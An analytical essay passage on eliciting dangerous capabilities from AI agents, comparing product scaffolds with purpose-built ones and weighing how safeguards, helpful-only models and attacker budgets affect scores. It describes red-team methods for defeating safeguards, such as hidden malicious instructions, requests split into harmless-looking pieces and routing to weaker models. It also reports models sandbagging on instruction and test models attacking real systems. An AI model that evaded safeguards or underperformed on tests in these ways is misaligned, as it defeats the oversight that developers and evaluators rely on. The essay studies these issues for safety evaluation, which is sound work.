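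OpenCode is a general coding agent, so the kernel study cannot show whether a specialised security scaffold would beat Claude Code. The study is still evidence against the idea that a product built for programming is a poor tool for writing attacks. Much of this kind of hacking consists of reading code, writing code and running it to see what happens, as ordinary programming does. The objection is stronger for security work that is less like programming, such as moving through a network of many machines, which neither Cybench nor the kernel tasks cover much.

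### AI research, biology and general tasks

Product agents also do well in the main comparison on AI research, which is relevant to OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small language model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, one AI chip, and ten hours to train the model to do well on a benchmark. The agents had no starting code and no human help. Each agent's final score combined results from four small models and seven benchmarks.

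GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached about 20% in Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, barely above the 7.5% that the small models scored before any training. Neither agent had a user to help it. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 18% in Google's own agent, Gemini CLI, and about 15% in OpenCode, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode. Rank and colleagues ran the OpenCode versions only once, and the products' scores varied by two to five points between runs, so only the gap for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is clear. A tester who had used only OpenCode would have concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not do this work.

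*ResearchGym* (2026), another set of AI research tasks, includes runs in Claude Code, Codex and a scaffold made for the benchmark. Overall performance was broadly similar across the three, but Claude Code and Codex ran different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the scaffolds themselves.

*LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as the amount of material in their context grows, provides the clearest case of a product's features hurting performance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower in the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, than without it. In one task, the model had to collect information about quizzes and assignments from a teaching website. It started many helper agents without giving them the tools they needed, so they returned nothing. The model then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used up, and it made up some of the details. Helper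 agents are useful for searching a large body of code, but here the product encouraged the model to use them in an unfamiliar setting.

Scaffolds that are not products show the same unevenness. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (June 2026) compared three of them on GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that may require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first was ReAct, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct. On the easier questions, its scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 3 points.

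Those figures leave out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those attempts as wrong answers shrinks the gap on the harder questions from 28 points to 14. ReAct also had a different set of tools, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

On the harder questions, Opus was the most sensitive to its scaffold of the three Claude models, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The Claude models gained from the planner, actor and rater, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no clear benefit. METR's preliminary results show the reverse, with GPT-5 doing better in the elaborate Triframe and Opus 4.5 in plain ReAct. These findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks, models and scaffolds all differ, but they suggest that a tester cannot tell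 in advance which scaffold will suit a model.

This supports the objection's claim that strength at one task may not carry over to another, but the claim applies equally to the testers' own scaffold. A scaffold that did well on hacking exercises may be a poor choice for biology, and one that suited last year's model may not suit this year's, as happened on CORE-Bench.

No published study appears to compare a product agent with another scaffold on dangerous biology tasks, where such evidence would be most useful. The nearest substitute is *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), in which agents organise harmless scientific knowledge, some of it biological. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 47.3% of tasks in OpenCode, 47.6% in Codex and 49.9% in Claude Code. Because the tasks mostly involve handling data, these small differences are weak evidence that the scaffold hardly matters in biology.

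Tests for biological risk do include some programming. *ABC-Bench* (2026) lists tasks such as writing code to alter genetic sequences, using bioinformatics software and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. A coding agent may be well suited to these tasks. But it has no obvious advantage in judging whether an experiment would work, or in helping someone at a laboratory bench who cannot get a culture to grow, so the doubt about product agents still applies to those parts of the problem.

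### Adapting the product or matching its score

Testers can remove part of the mismatch by adapting the product. METR's changes took little work. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark on making AI models run faster, adds a simple wrapper that restarts Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode if the agent stops before its time is up. In a dangerous-capability test, testers could also tell the agent that nobody will reply, ask it to reconsider its plan before submitting, and give it the specialist tools the field requires.

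An adapted agent differs from what customers use, so the identity version of the product floor has to allow such changes. It should also require testers to check that the changes help, because a new instruction can lower a score as easily as raise it. If testers have to use the product just as customers receive it, with no user and no suitable tools, the objection succeeds against that version of the rule, because the test would reproduce neither normal use of the product nor a serious attempt to elicit the capability.

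This objection is much weaker against the performance version, which requires testers to match the product's score rather than its software. If the product is bad at the dangerous tasks, testers can meet the condition easily and lose little by it. If the product is good at them, as Codex was at training small models, the comparison exposes a weakness in the evaluation scaffold that testers would otherwise have missed. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, similarly recommend finding the most a system can do by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. In their data, most scaffolds made for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one, but some models did worse in them.

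METR's experiment is good evidence that ReAct and Triframe come close to the product agents on METR's tasks with the two models it tested. A developer would still need a new comparison to justify using ReAct for a biology test.

The objection does show that a developer has to measure strength on the dangerous tasks themselves. A company could not defend a low score on a bioweapons test by saying it used the agent its own programmers rely on. In fields far from software, the product may be so weak that matching it proves little. Suppose the danger threshold on a biology test is 40%, and a model scores 10% in the product agent and 12% in the evaluation scaffold. The testers have met the performance version of the floor. But if the same model would score 45% with software for designing genetic sequences and instructions written by a virologist, their inability claim is still false, and comparing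 the scaffold with the product would not reveal the error. In such a field, testers need specialists to build the scaffold, however well the product performs.

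## Product safeguards lower the measured score

The objection is that a product's score on a dangerous task depends on its safeguards as well as its model's ability, which makes the score a poor minimum for capability elicitation. In ARTEMIS, a study of AI agents attacking a real computer network, Claude Code refused to start. An agent that refuses scores zero however able its model is. Under the performance version of the floor, a developer could even benefit from its own safeguards, because they would lower the score its testers have to match.

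The objection is right about the score. Whether it defeats the floor depends on whether testers can remove the safeguards and keep the scaffold.

### Where the safeguards sit

Trained refusals are part of the model, so changing the scaffold does not remove them. Anthropic measured them in Claude Code before it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, testers gave the model Claude Code's usual tools and instructions and made 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, ten times each. With no other safeguards running, the model refused 90.3% of the time. A developer can avoid most such refusals by running a helpful-only model in the same scaffold, an option that an outsider with an ordinary account does not have.

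Product instructions, which are text in the scaffold, can make a model more cautious. When Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, 94.67% of its answers were harmless without product instructions, and 99.53% were harmless with the instructions from Anthropic's chat service. A tester who controls the scaffold can delete the safety passages but has to keep the rest, because it may include instructions for using tools and planning a long task.

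Most classifiers run on the developer's servers, outside both the model and the scaffold. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards have two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything related to hacking to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. The developer can switch these safeguards off without changing the agent, but a customer can't. Claude Code also has its own classifier. In auto mode, now the default, this classifier blocks actions that look dangerous, so testers have to change that setting too.

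Some products hand a blocked request to a weaker model. The agent keeps working, and the result can look like an ordinary attempt by the stronger model. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, ran an automated attacker that hid malicious instructions in material Fable 5.1 would read while programming. Its attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time. But the older Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Gray Swan was measuring resistance to attack, but a capability score could also credit the weaker model's work to the stronger one. To correct for this, a tester needs a record of which model answered each request.

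A user's access tier determines which safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company considers potentially high-risk. OpenAI also planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. Two people running Astra in the same scaffold can therefore get different scores. The tier is tied to the account, so testers can change it without changing the scaffold if the developer agrees.

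A safeguard's effect on a score is hardest to separate from the model's capability when users cannot see the safeguard. In June 2026, the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 described a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models. In the passage, as quoted by a reader on Hacker News, the safeguard would limit Claude's effectiveness and "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic soon changed this, and in the revised description, found in a transcription of the card, the safeguard switches to an Opus model. Anthropic says this change makes it no different in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards. Under the original design, an outsider testing Fable 5 on AI research could have recorded a low score without any sign that a safeguard had caused it.

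### How blocking changes the score

In an invented example, a model without safeguards succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a set of hacking exercises, and the danger threshold is 50%. The product's safeguards block half of the attempts, regardless of difficulty, so the measured rate falls to 0.5 × 60% = 30%, well below the threshold. If a weaker model takes over the blocked attempts and succeeds in 20% of them, the rate rises to 30% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, still below the threshold.

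Testers often allow several attempts at each exercise and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. With five independent attempts, the model without safeguards would solve 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% of the exercises. If the blocks fall at random, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the model solves 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. But if the safeguards always block the same half of the exercises, retrying those doesn't help, and the model solves half of 99%, or 49.5%.

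| Safeguards (invented figures) | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 99.0% |
| Blocks at random | 30% | 83.2% |
| Blocks fixed by exercise | 30% | 49.5% |
| Blocks at random, weaker model takes over | 40% | 92.2% |
| Blocks fixed by exercise, weaker model takes over | 40% | 83.1% |

A score of 83% could thus come either from random blocks, which retries largely overcome, or from fixed blocks, with the weaker model doing all the work on half of the exercises.

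Fable 5.1's classifiers come closer to blocking the same requests every time. They let users search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in compiled programs, and Anthropic reports that they activated consistently across all its tests of hacking capability. Extra attempts would therefore reveal little more about what the model can do.

If testers know which attempts the safeguards blocked, they might leave those out, but this can give the wrong score when blocking is related to difficulty. In the invented example the two are unrelated, so leaving out the blocked attempts gives the correct score of 60%. Suppose instead that the model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the exercises and 30% of the time on the other half, and the safeguards block all the easy ones. Its true average is still 60%, but the measured score is 30%.

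Counting every blocked attempt as a success is safer. This gives 65% when the safeguards block the easy exercises and 80% in the original example. Both figures are too high, but neither would lead a developer to wrongly claim that the model lacks the capability.

### Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and the floor

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic publishes no hacking scores for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's classifiers pass flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Anthropic describes its performance on hacking tasks as "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's.

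The published scores come from Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. In one test, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, without some of the browser's usual protections. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 131 times. Opus 4.8 is older, so it would probably have succeeded less often than that.

If "the product" means Fable 5.1 as the public gets it, Anthropic could satisfy the performance version with any scaffold in which the model hacked as well as Opus 4.8. That floor would be useless for a model that completed 98% of the Firefox attacks, so Mythos 5.1 has to set the floor instead. The product score *p* in the argument for the floor should be the model's score in the product's scaffold with the safeguards removed, since an inability argument must hold without them.

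Ordinary businesses can get some of the ability that safeguards block in Fable 5.1 through another Anthropic product. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer.

Even Mythos 5.1 is not quite the right model to test. Anthropic says in one passage that it has no safeguards and in another that it has "more permissive" ones. The second description is more accurate, because the model refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code with only its trained refusals and the product's instructions in place. Refusals can't have mattered much in the Firefox test, where the model failed only five times, but they did in biology, so Anthropic took several of its reported biology scores from an earlier, helpful-only version.

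Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns gave very different results for the helpful-only version and the fully trained model. The helpful-only version ran two simulated campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and one to inflame social divisions. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the targets were simulated people. The fully trained model refused both tasks, so testing it alone would have shown no capability, even though Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous one.

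Removing the safeguards does not make the scaffold strong, however. Anthropic also ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, in which an agent must build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic switched off all safeguards but used the benchmark's own scaffold, which is the same for every model. When the scaffold prompted the model to continue after it had stopped early, the model's average rose from 11.80 to 12.61 of the 16 steps towards a full attack. There was no run in Claude Code to compare with, so the test does not show whether the scaffold met the floor.

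### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI corrects some scores instead of changing the model. For tests of whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both the raw score and a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct moved Astra above the 80% warning threshold on one test, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. Its score rose from 63.33% (38 correct answers) to 90% (54). On the other three tests, the correction added between 4 and 15 points and left Astra on the same side of the threshold.

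SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. If Astra refused only the 16 questions that OpenAI's correction added, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both corrections put Astra above the threshold that its raw score missed.

Counting refusals as successes suits a safety test because it errs towards caution, but it makes a model look more capable the more it refuses. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than to a change in ability.

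The method also fails if a model holds back without refusing. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected. Astra had been instructed to do so, but the result is still a reason not to assume that testers will notice every withheld answer. The method works better for single questions than for long tasks. If an agent refuses at the fortieth step of an attack, counting the whole attempt as a success may greatly exaggerate what the agent could have done.

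### Keeping the scaffold and removing the safeguards

A better remedy is to run a helpful-only model in the product's scaffold, with the safety instructions deleted, the classifiers off and no switching to a weaker model. This keeps the tools, context handling and helper agents that make the product strong, and removes most of what would artificially lower the score.

METR's 2024 guidelines support this objection. They class a failure as spurious if it has little to do with underlying capability, if a small amount of training or work on the scaffold would remove it, and if the same fix would work on nearly all tasks. The causes they list include ethical refusals and differences between the behaviour that suits a product and the behaviour that suits a test. The second of these describes product safeguards well. Under the guidelines, testers should fix every spurious failure by counting the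 attempt as a success, repairing the fault and continuing from that point, or removing the underlying cause and running the task again. OpenAI's correction for refusals is an example of the first method, and using a helpful-only model is an example of the third.

A developer might reply that refusals are not spurious when customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, because those customers cannot retrain it. But METR's guidelines say that someone may steal the model or an employee may modify it, and that it is hard to put a limit on what clever prompting can achieve. The developer's reply also relies on a safeguard, so it is not an argument that the model lacks the capability.

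The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar rule. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Teams must also have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that might artificially lower their estimates. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match the scaffolding of expected use, so the two appendices together come close to requiring the product's scaffold without its safeguards. But the words "if it exists" mean that a developer does not have to create a helpful-only model.

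Using the product's scaffold in this way is practical. When OpenAI's security experts tested whether Astra could attack well-protected software by itself, they ran it in the standard Codex scaffold at the highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but gave no technical advice. OpenAI reports that after 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and that it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Because Astra succeeded, the test shows it has this ability regardless of which safeguards were still on.

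### Problems with a helpful-only model

The helpful-only model may differ from the one that customers use. Anthropic's helpful-only model was an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1, and it still refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. It also suspects that some weaknesses the human testers noticed, such as overoptimistic plans, may be worse in the helpful-only version.

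OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on several tests of advanced biology. Three of them asked for predictions of unpublished laboratory results.

| What the model had to predict | Danger threshold | Astra | Helpful-only Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mutations in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

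The helpful-only model did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third, and neither version reached a threshold. Testers can therefore run both and take the better result, as OpenAI did with the protein test. But these tests required analysis with a limited set of tools, so they don't show how well a helpful-only model works in a full product agent. If a developer trains only the final model to manage helper agents or compaction, an earlier helpful-only version may use the same scaffold badly.

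Testers can check whether the helpful-only version is less capable than the released model by running both in the product on harmless tasks that need similar skills to the dangerous ones. If the released model repairs 70% of a set of software faults and the helpful-only version repairs 60%, the helpful-only version's score on dangerous tasks is probably too low as well. The developer should then train a better helpful-only version or allow a larger safety margin.

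Access is harder for outside evaluators to get. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent evaluators in most cases and gives them the access described in Appendix 3.4. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra for its capability tests and turned off the product's classifiers. Anthropic lets outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, but under tighter security rules it now requires external evaluations to run with the blocking classifiers on.

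Anthropic mentions this requirement in its account of Gray Swan's tests. It makes sense there because those tests are meant to show how well the public product resists attack. In a test of hacking ability, the same requirement could mean that an outsider measures Opus 4.8. Failure with the protected product would not be evidence of inability, although success would still prove ability.

Strong agents without safeguards are also dangerous to run. In 2026, models being tested for hacking ability attacked real systems more than once, and OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products would have prevented one such attack, on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has since encrypted versions of Astra and restricted access to them. It also monitors every internal run in which the model uses tools, and keeps staff on call who can stop the work. The Code tells signatories to adopt security measures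 suited to the risks of giving testers this kind of access.

Precautions in the test itself can lower a score. The current version of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known flaws into working attacks, keeps the agent offline and prevents it from installing software during a run. These restrictions make it harder for the agent to escape or cheat, but a real attacker would not face them. Testers can partly compensate by installing useful software beforehand.

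These hazards justify strict containment and may justify limiting who runs the tests, but they do not make a low score from the protected product a valid measure of the model's ability. If a developer thinks a model is too dangerous to run without safeguards even in an isolated laboratory, it already suspects the model may have the ability and should not claim that the model lacks it.

### Inability and protection

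A developer that cannot show its model is unable to cause harm may still have a good case for releasing a product, but it must argue that the safeguards work. Anthropic argues this for Fable 5.1 when it concludes that the model gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. Clymer and colleagues would call that a control argument, and the evidence for it comes from people trying to defeat the safeguards.

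Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try to reproduce known attacks with Fable 5.1. The company spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on this but never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it succeeded by splitting the job into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results by themselves. If so, the successes do not show that Fable 5.1 added much, but running the weaker models alone would be better evidence than Anthropic's expectation.

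An ordinary capability test of the protected product supports neither argument. The 30% score in the invented example does not show that the model lacks the capability, because the safeguards caused half of the attempts to fail. It is also weak evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker, because the testers did not try to get past them. Where signatories' safety decision depends on mitigations, Appendix 3.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires them to test those mitigations separately, including under deliberate attack.

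An argument that relies on safeguards fails if a thief copies the model and runs it elsewhere, because the classifiers stay on the developer's servers and the thief can train away the refusals. A sound inability argument would still hold unless the thief could add the missing ability through further training or a better scaffold.

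## A determined attacker may build something stronger

A criminal group with good programmers could take the model behind Claude Code or Codex, write its own scaffold for breaking into networks and keep improving it for months. Testers who only match the developer's product would learn too little about what that group could do.

An inability claim about a particular attacker is true only if that attacker cannot reach the danger threshold *T*. Let *a* be the best score the attacker could get from the model. An attacker who can use the product agent can get at least its score *p*, so *p* ≤ *a*. But *a* can be above *T* even when *p* is below it, so under this objection, a low product-agent score does not support the claim.

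The argument is valid, and anyone who treats the product floor as a minimum already accepts its conclusion. The open question is how far an attacker could raise the score above the product's. If most attackers could add only two or three points, a test at the floor would nearly settle whether the model lacks the capability. If they could double the score, the same test would be very weak evidence of inability, though a developer might still find it reassuring.

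The gap also depends on the attacker. *S*, the highest score anyone could realistically get, is the same for every claim about a given model, but *a* is lower for a lone amateur than for a government's hackers. A developer may therefore be right that the model cannot help the amateur cause a certain harm but wrong to say the same about the hackers.

### Standing in for the attacker

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a way to put an upper limit on *a*. A developer can't test the real attackers, so it has a red team stand in for them by prompting the model, retraining it and building scaffolds for it. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. The team is a bounding adversary if it is at least as dangerous as the attackers it stands in for. Its best score is then at least *a*, so if that score is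 below the threshold, the attackers' score would be too.

Redwood Research judges whether a team qualifies by comparing its labour and skill with those of the attackers it stands in for. In its example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all those terrorists together, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. If researchers publish a better way to build scaffolds, the contractors can read about it as soon as the terrorists can.

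Comparing testers only by the software they start with can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one team gets Claude Code and a single afternoon, while another gets a bare loop and three months. On the first day, the team with Claude Code has the better scaffold and meets the product floor. But the other team can spend its three months reading transcripts, fixing whatever made the model fail and trying again, as a serious attacker would. By the end, the second team is much more likely than the first to be a bounding adversary, even though it started with a worse scaffold.

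Ten testers working 40 hours a week for six weeks put in 2,400 hours, while five criminals working 40 hours a week for 48 weeks put in 9,600. To match the criminals, the testers would have to get about four times as much done per hour. That is possible, since the testers may have a helpful-only model and advice from the people who trained it. It is much less plausible if the attacker is a government agency with hundreds of staff.

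These comparisons of labour and skill rest on judgement, because nobody knows how many people a secret group employs or how good they are. A product agent's score is easier for a reviewer to check, but it cannot replace them, because an attacker may write software that did not exist on the day of the test.

Redwood Research restricts its method to deployments that stay fixed. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the research community can keep improving it, and no red team can substitute for that whole community. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond when the scores reach a dangerous level. It loses that option once someone steals a copy, so a claim that covers theft also needs a forecast of how much scaffolds and training methods will improve.

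### ARTEMIS on a university network

The most direct test of a purpose-built scaffold against a product agent comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which were reachable only through a private connection. The professionals and the agents all started with an ordinary student's access.

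The professionals each received $2,000 and were asked to work for at least ten hours. The AI agents included ARTEMIS, a scaffold that Lin and colleagues built for this kind of work. Its supervising agent keeps a to-do list and notes, and starts helper agents with instructions written for each task. A separate module tries to reproduce every weakness before ARTEMIS reports it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the scaffold summarises the work and starts a new session. The helpers run on a modified copy of Codex, which OpenAI publishes as open source.

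Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical difficulty. Severity was worth 8 points for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informative. Difficulty had two parts, one for detecting the weakness and one for exploiting it. An agent or person who exploited the weakness earned both, while one who only confirmed that it existed earned the detection points minus a fifth of the exploitation points.

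For example, some Dell servers on the network still had their factory passwords. Logging in to one of them earned 3 points for detection, 3 for exploitation and 8 for severity, or 14 in total. Confirming a minor web weakness with a detection score of 2 and an exploitation score of 8 earned 2 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.4 points.

Three scaffolds ran with the same model, GPT-5. CyAgent, the simplest, is the basic agent from the Cybench benchmark.

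| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Working time counted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 10 hours | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | Under 20 minutes | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Under 2 hours | 4 | 19.4 |

Suppose the danger threshold had been 50, between the scores of the sixth and seventh best of the ten professionals. A developer testing in ARTEMIS would have found the model above the threshold, but one testing in Codex would have found it 11.4 points below and might have claimed the model lacked the capability. A safety margin of 10 points would not have prevented that false claim, since the two scores are 14.6 points apart.

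The study is weaker evidence about the size of the gap than these figures suggest. Each combination of scaffold and model had one run, and Lin and colleagues say their samples are too small for statistical tests. Logging in to one server with a factory password is worth nearly the whole gap. ARTEMIS received 14 points for each of two such servers, an older and a newer kind. If the judges had counted them as a single finding, ARTEMIS would have scored 39.2 and led Codex by less than a point. The judges also gave one professional separate credit for similar flaws on three kinds of Dell device, so they did not favour ARTEMIS here, but the result is fragile because it depends on how they grouped two findings.

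ARTEMIS also ran for much longer than Codex. It ran for 16 hours, of which Lin and colleagues counted the first ten, while Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, treating the task as complete. Some of ARTEMIS's advantage may come simply from working longer. A tester could have restarted Codex each time it stopped, but nobody tried this on the university network. The objection holds even if persistence explains the gap, because restarting an agent is one of the easiest things for an attacker to do. Testers can close the gap with a few lines of code if persistence explains most of it, but they need a much larger project if the explanation is the supervisor and the tailored instructions.

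ARTEMIS also ran with a mixture of other models. In that configuration it scored 95.2 and came second overall, behind one professional. This is the study's best-known result, but it provides little evidence about scaffolds because both the models and their arrangement changed. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two ARTEMIS scores to the models.

On the Cybench capture-the-flag exercises, ARTEMIS gave GPT-5 no significant advantage. The model solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, which fits a difference of one exercise out of 37. On the university network, the same two scaffolds scored 53.2 and 19.4. Lin and colleagues had expected little gain on Cybench, because each exercise involves a single machine, while ARTEMIS improves planning over long jobs and adds no knowledge of hacking. A developer who used these exercises to estimate the gain from a better scaffold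 would have put it at about 6%, but on the network ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as high as CyAgent.

Lin and colleagues also chose four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and ran ARTEMIS again with hints of varying detail. It found each of the four at least once. They conclude that the agent's difficulty was recognising promising places to look, and that it could usually carry out the attack. An expert who points the agent in the right direction may therefore get much more out of it than an unattended test would show.

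The network was also easier to attack than usual, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. This probably raised all the scores, so they do not show how far a real intruder would get.

### What modest budgets add

An attacker can also leave the scaffold mostly alone and spend more on running it. In METR's early experiments, published in 2024, this extra effort helped little. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the model's success rate in a basic scaffold from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Performance had also levelled off by the end of the 500,000-token budget for each task. METR tentatively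 concluded that it was hard to improve dramatically on a model whose developer had already trained it well for agent work.

That conclusion suited the models of the time, but it has not held up well for hacking, where an agent can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker has an open 32-billion-parameter model and a basic hacking scaffold, but no help from experts or stronger models.

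They tried five ways to spend the money:

- making more attempts at each exercise
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold

On 36 test exercises from a competition for high-school students, the basic agent succeeded 58% of the time. Rewriting the instructions after each failure was the best use of the budget. It gave a relative improvement of more than 40%, which would bring the success rate to at least 81%. Training the model on successes also helped, although it had only 33 to learn from.

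Part of the 40% comes from allowing several attempts, since the 58% is a rate for single attempts. The gain is real for an attacker who can copy a program and work on it at home, but much smaller for one who faces a live login page that locks the account after a few failures. The exercises were also easy and the model was weak by current standards, so the exact figure has little bearing on the models developers now test. The more useful result is that a very small budget produced a large change without a skilled operator. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and show that it has.

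With recent models, the score may keep improving for a long time as the token budget grows. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with budgets far above the usual ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models could solve about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attacker with $1,000 could pay for about a hundred runs.

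AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the model would reach about 35% with 100 million. If the danger threshold were 33%, a test that stopped at 50 million tokens would support an inability claim that an attacker could refute by using twice as many tokens.

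McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The scaffold was a simple loop with automatic summaries, so a better one might have improved the results further. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's 50%. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from about two hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, on less than 30 million tokens.

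The effect of a larger token budget varies by field. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the largest usual budget and gained 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A person planning a biological attack often has no quick way to check a step, so a large token budget may help them less than it would help a hacker.

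Customers can also buy many of these extra tokens. If testers run the product agent at the highest budget a customer could reasonably afford, *p* already includes much of the gain and is closer to *a*. The attacker-budget studies therefore partly support a strict reading of the product floor.

### The scaffold that took Opus 4.6 past a threshold

Developers can find such gaps in their own tests. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one exercise asked the model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic for an AI system. The threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic treated as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. According to Anthropic's system card, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new experimental scaffold, more than double its result in the standard setup. The standard result must therefore have been below 214-fold, well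 short of the threshold.

Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were holding the model back more than any basic limit on the model's ability was. The result shows that a team with full access to a model can miss half of what the model can do on a task until someone tries a different scaffold. Because the comparison was with the standard test setup, it does not show how a special scaffold would compare with Claude Code.

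Opus 4.6 had exceeded the thresholds on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether three months of better scaffolds and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. This question is closer to an attacker's position than a test score is, because it concerns what people could build with the model given time. At first, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted those five, found that they had meant something easier or had changed their minds, and reported that none of the 16 believed it. Anthropic followed up only the answers that counted against its claim, so the follow-up could move the result only in Anthropic's favor, although the five may well have misunderstood the question. Anthropic called this case for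 ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model".

### What one group of attackers used

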